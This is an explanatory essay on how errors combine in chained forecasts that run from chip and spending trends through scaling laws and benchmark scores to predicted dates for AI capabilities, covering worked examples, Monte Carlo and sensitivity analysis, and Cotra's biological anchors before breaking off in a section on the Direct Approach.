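# Error propagation in forecasts that run from chips to AI capabilities

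## What a compute-to-capability forecast is

A compute-to-capability forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do from an estimate of how much computing power their developers will have. Forecasters use it for questions such as when AI could write software without human help. They reason from chips, electricity and money, which are easier to measure than ability. The idea is old. *GATE* (2025), a paper by the research group Epoch AI on its own forecasting model, recounts that I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil all expected human-level AI to need about as much computing power as the human brain.

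Newer forecasts are more elaborate. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, divide the problem in two: how much compute there will be at a given time, and how that compute will turn into capability. They think the first half tractable, because compute has grown at a fairly steady rate for a decade or longer, and the second half hard. Many forecasters cut both halves into smaller steps. The result is a chained model, which computes capability step by step from earlier quantities, and each step is a link. A full chain has six links:

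1. Chip and energy trends give the amount of computation that a dollar or a watt will buy in a given year.
2. Spending on chips and data centres turns that price into the compute available to a company.
3. The company's choices about how to use its compute fix the size of its largest training run.
4. A fitted formula converts the size of the run into the model's average prediction error, or loss.
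5. Another fitted formula converts loss, or compute itself, into scores on tests of ability.
6. An economic model converts those abilities into effects on work, research and output.

Not every chained model has all six. GATE goes straight from compute to the share of work tasks that AI can automate, with no loss or test score in between. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* covers compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, then what AI might do in software engineering, mathematics, biology and weather prediction.

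### From chips to a training run

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two real numbers. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. GATE's example is Nvidia's H100, the leading chip for AI training when the paper came out, which cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Running continuously for a year, it would perform roughly 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 10¹⁸ per dollar of its purchase price. Forecasters compare such numbers in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10²² is four orders of magnitude above 10¹⁸.

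According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), AI chips have delivered 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Buyers have also spent more, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These chips need electricity to run. The largest AI data centres now have nearly a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes, and a new site of that size takes about two years to build.

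Training is the process in which a developer feeds data to a model and adjusts the numbers inside it until its predictions improve. Training compute is the number of FLOP in the final training run. It depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work together and how long the run lasts. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over the same period, the duration of their runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, which sees economic reasons not to train for longer than about nine months. Developers also use compute outside the final run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. The largest run in a mid-2026 summary by Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

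### From a training run to a score

A language model first learns by predicting text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. The loss is the average, over a large body of text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually came next. If a model always gave the right word a probability of one half, its loss would be 0.69; with a probability of one tenth, its loss would be 2.3. A lower loss is better, but no model reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable.

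A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss as a function of compute, model size or data. The usual form is a power law:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, L₀ is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the loss above L₀ is the reducible loss. Researchers find L₀, a and α by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. If α is 0.1, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, from any starting point on the curve.

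Researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute each year, which is called algorithmic progress. In the studies that GATE draws on, the compute required for a fixed level of performance halves every 9 to 16 months. Forecasters combine this with training compute to get effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. In an example from the compute-based framework of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly gains from hardware (1.5-fold), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithms (threefold) to get 11.25, which they round down to one order of magnitude a year.

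Researchers usually cannot observe the algorithmic factor directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they typically estimate it as whatever gain in capability the growth of compute leaves unexplained, so a mistake in the compute figures also distorts the estimate of algorithmic progress. A single number also does not show how the factor varies with scale. GATE notes that an innovation might save a factor of two in a tiny model and a factor of ten in a huge one.

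A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Benchmarks are kept separate from loss because, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned, scaling laws predict loss reliably but loss was an unreliable guide to performance on any one task. Forecasts also often use two broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

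Some of the recent gain in scores comes from outside the text-prediction stage. Developers now put models through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (practice by trial and reward) on tasks whose answers a computer can check. They also let finished models compute for longer on each question. The top ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models combined the two methods, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. GATE treats extra computation during use as a partial substitute for training, with 10 to 100 times more of it replacing about a tenfold increase in training compute.

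The last link is economic. In GATE, a larger training run lets AI take over more kinds of tasks, and more compute for running the trained model supplies more "digital workers" to do them. Output then rises, and part of it pays for more chips and research, which makes the chain a loop.

### Industrial laws

The start of the chain, unlike the later links, is backed by decades of data from industries where costs and output changed at a remarkably even pace. An industrial law is a numerical regularity of this kind. It summarises past data, and no principle of physics guarantees that the pattern will continue.

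Moore's law is the most famous example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and projected that this would continue for another ten years. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling every two years, which is 41 per cent a year, or a factor of 32 in a decade. In 2015 he described the original projection as "a wild extrapolation". Chip makers nonetheless stayed close to the revised pace for decades, partly because they used it to set research targets.

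The experience curve is older and applies more widely. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, found that each doubling of total aircraft production cut the labour needed to build an aircraft by 20 per cent. Three doublings bring labour down to about half, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51. In other industries the reduction per doubling ranges from a couple of per cent to about 30 per cent, and in most of them it stays constant as production grows.

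Moore's law predicts cost from time and the experience curve predicts it from cumulative output, but they often give the same forecast. If cost falls with time as e^(−mt) while cumulative output grows as e^(gt), then eliminating t makes cost proportional to cumulative output raised to the power −m/g, which is an experience curve. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, examined 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and found that cumulative output grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. They also concluded that costs could be forecast, with errors that grow with the forecast horizon.

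Exponential trends appeal to forecasters because they are straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which anyone can extend without knowing why they are straight. The product of exponential trends is itself exponential, so growth in hardware, spending and algorithms can be combined into a single growth rate. The scaling law also has the same mathematical form as Wright's experience curve, with reducible loss falling by a fixed percentage each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, as labour does each time output doubles. These properties make it easy to treat the whole chain as a single industrial law.

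That step deserves some suspicion because the industrial part of the chain is small. In the figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows by a factor of 11.25 a year. Better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, which is about a sixth of the growth in orders of magnitude. The rest comes from investors' decisions and researchers' discoveries.

### A toy forecast

The example below uses invented round numbers. A company spends $1 billion on compute this year, and each dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP. Its newest model scores 30 per cent on some benchmark, and a forecaster wants to predict the score of the model the company will train four years from now.

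| Quantity | Invented rule | Now | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | doubles every two years | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Yearly spending on compute | rises 25-fold | $1 billion | $25 billion |
| Available compute | FLOP per dollar × spending | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Training compute | a tenth of available compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Effective compute, in today's FLOP | algorithms become ten times as efficient | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP |
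| Reducible loss | falls by a fifth for each tenfold rise in effective compute | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Benchmark score | gains 10 points for each 0.10 off the loss | 30% | 79% |

Reading down the table, the forecaster starts with chips that follow Moore's pace and give four times as much computation per dollar. Spending 25 times as much money raises total computation to 100 times its starting level, and better algorithms raise the effective total to 1,000 times, or three orders of magnitude. Each order of magnitude cuts the remaining reducible loss by a fifth, so the loss falls by 0.49, which adds 49 points to the score.

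Published forecasts more often run the other way, from a capability to a date. A forecaster might believe, for example, that a model becomes useful for some job at a score of 70 per cent. That score requires a reducible loss of 0.60, which takes 2.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today. Effective compute grows by three orders of magnitude in four years, so the model should arrive in about three years.

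### The question

The toy forecast yields one date, which depends on every row of the table. A forecaster could defend the top row with half a century of chip data. The evidence for the bottom rows is much more recent, and the formulas there may not hold for models far larger than those used to fit them. The reliability of the date therefore depends on whether uncertainty in the industrial trends grows down the chain, and whether it shrinks or cancels at some links.

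Forecasters take three positions on how to forecast AI capabilities. Some would model every link from chips to capabilities, because a trend can slow when chips, money or researchers run short, and a forecast shows the slowdown only if it includes those inputs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) applies much of this reasoning to forecasting when AI could take over all of a company's coding. Others prefer direct extrapolation, which extends the past trend of a capability measure without modelling its causes. They favour the time horizon, which doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A third group trusts neither method to give a date. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements, and Genewein and colleagues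 warn that exponential growth can widen the margins of error until the median forecast is of little use for decisions.

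## How errors combine along a chain

Forecasters agree on how to calculate errors even when they disagree about whether to model every link. When a link turns x into y, the forecast of y can be wrong because x was wrong (an input error) or because the formula relating them was wrong (a relation error). The link's elasticity, the percentage change in y when x changes by one per cent, determines how much of an input error reaches y.

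A power law shows the rule most simply. If y = k × x^b, then ln y = ln k + b × ln x. A forecaster whose ln x is too high by some amount will get a ln y that is too high by b times that amount, so b is the elasticity. Adding the relation error gives:

output error = elasticity × input error + relation error

These errors are differences between logarithms, which are close to percentage errors when small. A link with an elasticity of 0.2 turns a 5 per cent error into 1 per cent, and a link with an elasticity of 3 turns it into about 15 per cent. Most links are not exact power laws, but any smooth curve resembles one over a short enough range. For these links, multiplying the error by the elasticity is a first-order approximation because it ignores the bend in the curve.

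Now join two links, with elasticities b₁ and b₂ and relation errors r₁ and r₂. If the starting quantity has an error of e₀, then:

final error = b₂b₁e₀ + b₂r₁ + r₂

Each later link multiplies an earlier error by its elasticity, while the last link's own error reaches the forecast in full. If the elasticities are 0.2 and then 3, a 5 per cent error in the starting quantity (e₀) becomes a 3 per cent error in the forecast, but a 5 per cent error in the first link's relation (r₁) becomes 15 per cent. Decades of good chip data make e₀ small but don't reduce r₁ or the second link's error, r₂.

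Laboratories use the same rule when they calculate one quantity from several measurements. The standard guide, from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2008), calls it the law of propagation of uncertainty. For independent inputs, the laboratory multiplies the standard deviation of each input by the slope of the output against that input, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root to get the output's standard deviation. When the formula is a product of powers with known exponents, taking logarithms makes the rule's straight-line approximation exact.

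### Independent and shared errors

A chained model multiplies many quantities, such as FLOP per dollar by dollars, or training compute by the gain from algorithms. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the errors in those logarithms add. The size of the total error depends on whether the individual errors have a common cause.

Suppose a forecaster multiplies four quantities, each uncertain by a factor of 2, meaning that the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. The logarithm of each quantity then has a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.69. If the errors are independent, some estimates will probably be too high and others too low. The variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √4 × 0.69 = 1.39, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 4. If the errors are fully correlated, the estimates are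 all too high or all too low. The standard deviations add to 2.77, and the product is uncertain by a factor of 16. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair gives a factor of about 9.

JCGM's guide gives an example of how overlooking a common cause can understate uncertainty. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects the ten in series. Treating their errors as independent gives an uncertainty of 0.32 ohm for the total resistance. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because any error in the reference is repeated in all ten resistors. JCGM recommends including the common influence as a separate input to the calculation.

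Compute growth is a common influence of this kind in AI forecasts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. After a short adjustment, algorithmic progress in their model grows in proportion to experimental compute. If a company's compute grows half as fast, the time horizon of its models also grows half as fast.

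A forecaster who overlooks how algorithmic progress depends on compute growth will underestimate the effect of a slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, or 0.70 orders of magnitude, so effective compute has grown by 1.24 orders of magnitude a year. If compute growth halves to 0.35 orders of magnitude and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, growth in effective compute falls by 28 per cent. If algorithmic progress halves too, it falls by 50 per cent. The dependence would be weaker if human or AI researchers could make progress without more compute, a possibility that the main version of the model leaves out.

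A common cause can also make errors cancel, because researchers usually infer algorithmic progress from the part of overall progress that compute growth doesn't explain. Suppose compute really grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms improve by 0.7, but a researcher overestimates compute growth as 0.7. The researcher will then estimate algorithmic progress as 0.5, and the total of 1.2 will be right for as long as both trends continue. If compute growth then halves while algorithmic progress stays the same, the true total will be 0.95, but the researcher will predict 0.85.

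### What another link costs

City planners faced the problem of long chains before AI forecasters did. In the 1960s, a typical road-planning model had a dozen steps, from predicted employment to population to travel patterns to the highway capacity a city would need. Alonso (1967), in *The Quality of Data and the Choice and Design of Predictive Models*, advised planners to "avoid as far as possible models which proceed by chains".

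His argument was about the trade-off between relation error and input error. Suppose a crude model has usually been off by 30 per cent, and a perfect formula multiplies five quantities. If each quantity has an independent error of 10 per cent, the formula is off by about 22 per cent and beats the crude model. In a country with poorer statistics, the crude model might be off by 40 per cent and each quantity by 20 per cent. The formula is then off by about 45 per cent, and the planner would do better with the crude model.

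Alonso concluded that prediction error is lowest at some intermediate level of complexity, and that worse data call for a simpler model. He was not sure that the urban models of his day were too complex by this standard. *Models and numbers* (2021) recounts a similar conjecture by O'Neill. Neither idea determines how long an AI chain should be, because that depends on how large the chain's errors are.

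He also noted that raising an uncertain quantity to a power between −1 and 1 reduces the relative error, whereas multiplying, dividing and subtracting uncertain quantities all increase it. This exception matters for AI because a scaling law raises compute to such a power.

### Shrinking an error and then enlarging it

In this illustrative example, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.15 (published exponents for language models are also well below one in size). A forecaster expects a reducible loss of 0.50, but the company trains with three times as much compute as expected. Since 3^(−0.15) is 0.85, this threefold error in compute makes the loss only about 15 per cent lower than forecast, at 0.42.

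The next link converts the loss into a benchmark score. Suppose the score follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat near 0 and 100 per cent and steepest in the middle:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (0.50 − L)))

L is the reducible loss, and the slope s measures how sharply the score responds to loss. A model with the expected loss scores 50 per cent whatever the slope. The table shows the score when compute is higher or lower than expected.

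| | A third of expected compute | Expected compute | Three times expected compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Score on a steep curve (s = 20) | 14% | 50% | 82% |
| Score on a shallow curve (s = 4) | 41% | 50% | 57.5% |

On the steep curve, the small error in loss has become a large error in the score. The two links are easiest to compare using odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Three times as much compute multiplies the odds by 4.6 on the steep curve, which is more than the original error of 3, and by only 1.36 on the shallow one. Near the expected loss, the elasticity of the odds with respect to loss is −20 × 0.50 = −10 on the steep curve and −2 on the shallow one. Multiplying by −0.15, the elasticity of loss with respect to compute, gives 1.5 and 0.3 for the two links together, so the steep chain enlarges errors and the shallow chain shrinks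 them. For the steep chain, the first-order rule predicts that the odds grow by a factor of 3^1.5, or 5.2, instead of 4.6, because it ignores the bend in the scaling law.

A forecaster can't tell from the chip data which of these curves a benchmark follows, and real benchmarks may follow neither. A high starting score also hides errors. If the forecaster had expected 95 per cent on the steep curve, three times the compute would have produced about 98 per cent. At that level the model already answers nearly all the questions correctly, so its score can't rise much and is no longer a good measure of its ability.

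Relation errors, by contrast, grow with the distance between the forecast and the data. Suppose the true exponent is −0.12 and the forecaster uses −0.15. Over a threefold increase in compute, the actual loss will be about 3 per cent higher than forecast. Over a thousandfold increase it will be 23 per cent higher, for example 0.62 instead of 0.50. On the steep curve, the score will then be 9 per cent instead of 50, even if the compute forecast was exactly right.

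### Errors in dates

If a capability needs D more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, the capability arrives in D/g years. For independent errors, the first-order rule is:

(error in date / date)² = (error in D / D)² + (error in g / g)²

If D = 6 ± 2 and g = 1 ± 0.2, where each range is one standard deviation, the expected wait is six years. The right-hand side is 0.111 + 0.040 = 0.151, and its square root is 0.39, so the wait is uncertain by 0.39 × 6, or about 2.3 years. Uncertainty in the target accounts for about three quarters of the variance (0.111 out of 0.151).

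Even trend data that gave the exact growth rate would reduce the uncertainty only from 2.3 years to 2.0, whereas learning the target exactly would reduce it to 1.2. Genewein and colleagues estimate that chips account for only about a sixth of the growth in effective compute, so a perfect chip forecast would remove only part of the uncertainty that comes from the growth rate.

Each additional order of magnitude in the target adds 1/g years to the forecast. Some forecasters take the target from estimates of the brain's computing power, which vary by orders of magnitude. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, modest changes in the biological estimates can move such forecasts by decades. For example, if g fell to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year once companies stopped raising their budgets, raising the target by four orders of magnitude would add 20 years.

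The range of dates is also lopsided, because growth below the expected rate delays a date by more than growth the same amount above it brings the date forward. Reaching a target of 8 with growth of 0.8 a year takes ten years, four more than expected. Reaching a target of 4 with growth of 1.2 a year takes 3.3 years, or 2.7 fewer than expected.

An error in the growth rate matters more in longer forecasts because it recurs every year. A rate that is wrong by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year puts effective compute off by a factor of 1.6 after one year, 10 after five years and 100 after ten. If growth instead varied at random around the right average, with an independent error of 0.2 each year, the errors would partly cancel, and the total after ten years would be 0.2 × √10 = 0.63 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4. In the date formula, the error in the target adds two years of uncertainty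 however far away the target is, while the error in growth adds a fifth of the wait, so the growth error is larger when the wait is more than ten years.

Small errors in old data can cause large errors in predicted growth. Alonso supposed that two censuses, each accurate to 1 per cent, put a population at 100 in 1950 and 105 in 1960. Extending that growth rate to 1980 gives a population of 115.8, with an error of 3.5 per cent. But the predicted increase since 1960 is 10.8 ± 4.0, an error of 38 per cent, because the growth rate came from a small difference between two large numbers.

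Estimates of AI growth rates are much less certain than census figures. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, uses a continuous growth rate for algorithmic progress of 1.27 a year, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.67 to 3.61. This is a 3.6-fold gain each year, with an interval from twofold to 37-fold. Over five years, the low rate would multiply efficiency by about 30 and the high rate by about 70 million. Five years at the high rate is hard to believe, but a forecaster who draws rates from this interval and holds each one constant will include such cases.

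A slowdown in compute growth also delays distant milestones more than near ones. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. The model predicts a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent success, which takes longer to reach, the delay is seven years.

### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

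The simplest way to forecast along a chain is to use one best guess for each link. The Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many detectable civilisations the galaxy contains, shows how this can go wrong. It multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the lifetime of a civilisation, and people usually enter one number for each. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that a single number implies complete certainty.

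"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" illustrates this with nine factors whose product is the probability that a star has intelligent life around it. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have intelligent life around 100 of them. If the probability were known to be exactly one in a billion, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. In repeated random draws of the nine factors, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of cases.

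Multiplying the best guesses gives the correct average, since the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But a few draws with very many inhabited stars raise that average, and in half of the draws the expected number of inhabited stars is below about nine. A forecaster who wants to know whether something will happen at all needs the whole distribution.

Sandberg and colleagues put realistic ranges into the Drake equation. The mean number of civilisations was 27 million and the median was 0.32. Uncertainty about one factor, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, was enough to produce this result. Even when they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, they found a 41 per cent chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy. They allowed about 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty for that factor, far more than any link in an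 AI forecast has, so the same effect is much weaker in AI forecasts.

A related problem affects forecast dates, because dividing the distance by the average growth rate gives a different answer from averaging the waits at each rate. Suppose a target is six orders of magnitude away and growth is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing by the average rate of 1 gives six years. The wait is twelve years at the slower rate and four at the faster one, for an average of eight.

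### Monte Carlo and sensitivity analysis

A forecaster can avoid these mistakes with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the chain thousands of times. Each run draws a value for every input from that input's probability distribution and calculates the result. Together, the results show how likely each date is. The method needs no straight-line approximation, and JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) recommends it as the standard for checking the first-order rule. If the inputs depend on one another, the forecaster must also specify how. JCGM warns that ignoring such dependencies without good reason can lead to wrong decisions.

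METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses a model with eight parameters and draws their values independently. In the median simulation, AI automates 99 per cent of AI research by mid-2032. The model uses a single growth path each for compute and the human workforce, so the range of dates does not reflect uncertainty about either.

The width of the result also depends on how the forecaster builds each distribution. For one of its growth rates, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* pools four figures, from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, into a distribution with a median of 0.92 and 95 per cent of draws between about 0.4 and 2.0. The width of this distribution comes from the average uncertainty that the four sources report, not from the differences between their figures, so the simulation will almost never draw a rate as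 low as 0.09, the lowest of the four.

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs cause the spread in a forecast. Variance-based methods, also called Sobol' methods, divide the variance of the output among the inputs. An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the forecaster could fix that input (*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, 2022). Its total index also includes the variance it causes in combination with other inputs. The difference between the total index and the first-order index measures interaction (*A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings*, 2025).

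In the date example, the target and growth interact slightly, because an extra order of magnitude takes more years when growth is slow. If growth follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve in its logarithm) with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the target alone accounts for 71 per cent of the variance in the date, growth alone for 26 per cent, and their interaction for 3 per cent. The first-order rule gave 74 and 26 per cent, a good approximation here.

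In Kwa's model, the two inputs that delay automation most are how quickly software improvements become harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more of the work. Neither is an industrial trend. Kwa varied one parameter at a time but drew the others from their distributions, which lets the parameters interact.

Many analysts test a model by moving one input at a time while holding the others at their central values, which *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes as a perfunctory test. This method covers little of the range of possible inputs. If the ranges of eight inputs are the sides of an eight-dimensional cube, moving one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest ball that fits inside, which fills 1.6 per cent of the cube. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and in 33 dimensions the ball fills about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the cube. Most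 of the space is in the corners, where many inputs are extreme at once. *Mind the hubris* (2022) argues that adding parameters to a model enlarges these corners, and that interactions there tend to make its output more uncertain.

### Missing links and wrong formulas

Both methods vary the inputs of a model the forecaster has already written down, so neither can detect a link the forecaster left out. A chain that ran only from pretraining compute to loss to scores would have missed the faster gains of reasoning models, however many times it was run. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) makes the same point about energy forecasts, where the most influential uncertainties may lie outside the model's structure.

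A forecast's calculated uncertainty also leaves out the chance that a formula is wrong, unless the forecaster makes the formula's shape a parameter. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. Kwa reports that changing it could move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model omits this parameter and assumes that growth does not speed up in this way, because Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to estimate the parameter. That choice is defensible, but it leaves some unresolved uncertainty out of the calculation. Climate scientists run several models with different structures partly for this reason.

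*Probing the Improbable* (2008), which examines risk estimates for rare disasters, treats any calculated probability as conditional on the argument behind it being correct. The argument can fail through its theory, model or arithmetic. A forecaster can adjust for this by hand. Suppose a simulation gives an 80 per cent chance that some capability will arrive by 2035, the forecaster is 70 per cent confident in the structure of the chain, and the chance would be 40 per cent if the structure were wrong. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 68 per cent. The forecaster has to estimate the 70 and 40 per cent by judgement, because more runs of the simulation would only make the 80 per cent figure more precise.

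## The case for modelling every link

Forecasters who build chained models prefer them to trend lines because a chain gives reasons for AI's improvement, which a trend line does not. They hold this preference even though they know that a simulation cannot reveal a link they left out. Many of them agree with Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* that the availability of useful compute matters most to AI progress.

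If that is right, anything that changes the supply of compute should change the forecast. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon trend assumes that compute will keep growing as fast as before, which is the AI Futures Project's first complaint about plain extrapolation. A forecaster who models the chain can lower the spending figure, or cut the chip supply to a country under export controls, and recalculate the date. The group also uses its model to estimate what would happen if governments reduced the compute available for AI development.

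Chains also let people argue about one input at a time. Someone with no view on when AI will match human experts may have a good estimate of chip prices in 2030. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects forecasting tournament participants' estimates of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. A sceptic can put those figures into the chain and see how far the forecast date moves.

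The AI Futures Project also argues, more modestly, that everyone who forecasts AI weighs many considerations and that a model makes this weighing visible. The group acknowledges that data support only some of its parameters and that the rest are guesses, which readers can change.

### Requirements taken from biology

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method compares the compute needed to train such a model with the compute a developer can buy.

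Nobody knew the first quantity, so Cotra estimated it from the human brain. She counted the computation that went into producing a brain in six ways, which she called anchors. The table gives her weight for each anchor and the median requirement as summarised by Epoch AI, in FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
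| Short-horizon network | A brain-scale network, with training examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | As above for short horizon, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | As above for short horizon, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
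| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors require little more than multiplication. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total, and Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. For evolution, she multiplied 10²⁵ FLOP per second, her estimate for all the ancestors alive at one time, by 10¹⁶ seconds.

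The three network anchors use a formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs in a "subjective second", the time the model takes to process what a person processes in one second. H is the length of one training example in subjective seconds. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The model needs K × P^α training examples, with α around 0.8. Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴.

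F affects training compute more than it appears to, because Cotra assumed that P rises in proportion to F. A tenfold error in the brain's speed therefore becomes an error of nearly two orders of magnitude in training compute. Training compute rises only in proportion to H, but Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible for H, and she called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

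She then put wide uncertainty ranges around the medians. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, she used a skewed bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. She also removed very low values, because if 10²³ FLOP (the amount DeepMind used to train its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar) were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10 per cent of the short-horizon network's.

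As in the toy forecast, the date comes from dividing the remaining orders of magnitude of computation by the number gained each year. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, that algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, and that spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025. Together, these trends add about 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap of five orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians moves the date by 13 years. All three trends also have ceilings, with spending limited to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP, and each order of magnitude takes longer to gain once growth reaches those ceilings.

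The result was a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and an 8 per cent chance before 2030. Nearly all of the spread comes from the requirement, because chip prices and spending each follow a single path and each anchor has a fixed rate and limit for algorithmic progress. A single number can also make the requirement itself look more certain than it should. For example, the genome anchor has a narrower range than the network anchors mainly because Cotra entered the size of the genome as one figure.

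Cotra's conservative and aggressive versions of the forecast had medians of 2080 and 2040. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits on the date, which seems the right use for a requirement this uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises much of the reasoning but concedes that the 2050s no longer look plausible as a central estimate.

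### Requirements taken from loss

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) raised two objections to Cotra's method. Its estimates of the compute required spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and it predicted no milestones before human-level AI, so nobody could test it before then. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, uses the scaling law for loss instead of comparisons with the brain.

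The reducible loss exists because the model's probabilities differ from those of human writers. Suppose an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities reads a text to decide whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token (a word or a fragment of one) shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds, on average, by the reducible loss.

A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90 per cent confidence needs a total shift of about 1.76 on average. The threshold is ln 9, or 2.20, and the judge reaches the correct one nine times in ten and the wrong one otherwise, so the average is 0.8 × 2.20. Human judges learn more slowly than an ideal one, by a "slowdown" factor. The length of text that a human judge needs, which Barnett and Besiroglu call k-performance, is then:

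k = 1.76 × slowdown / reducible loss

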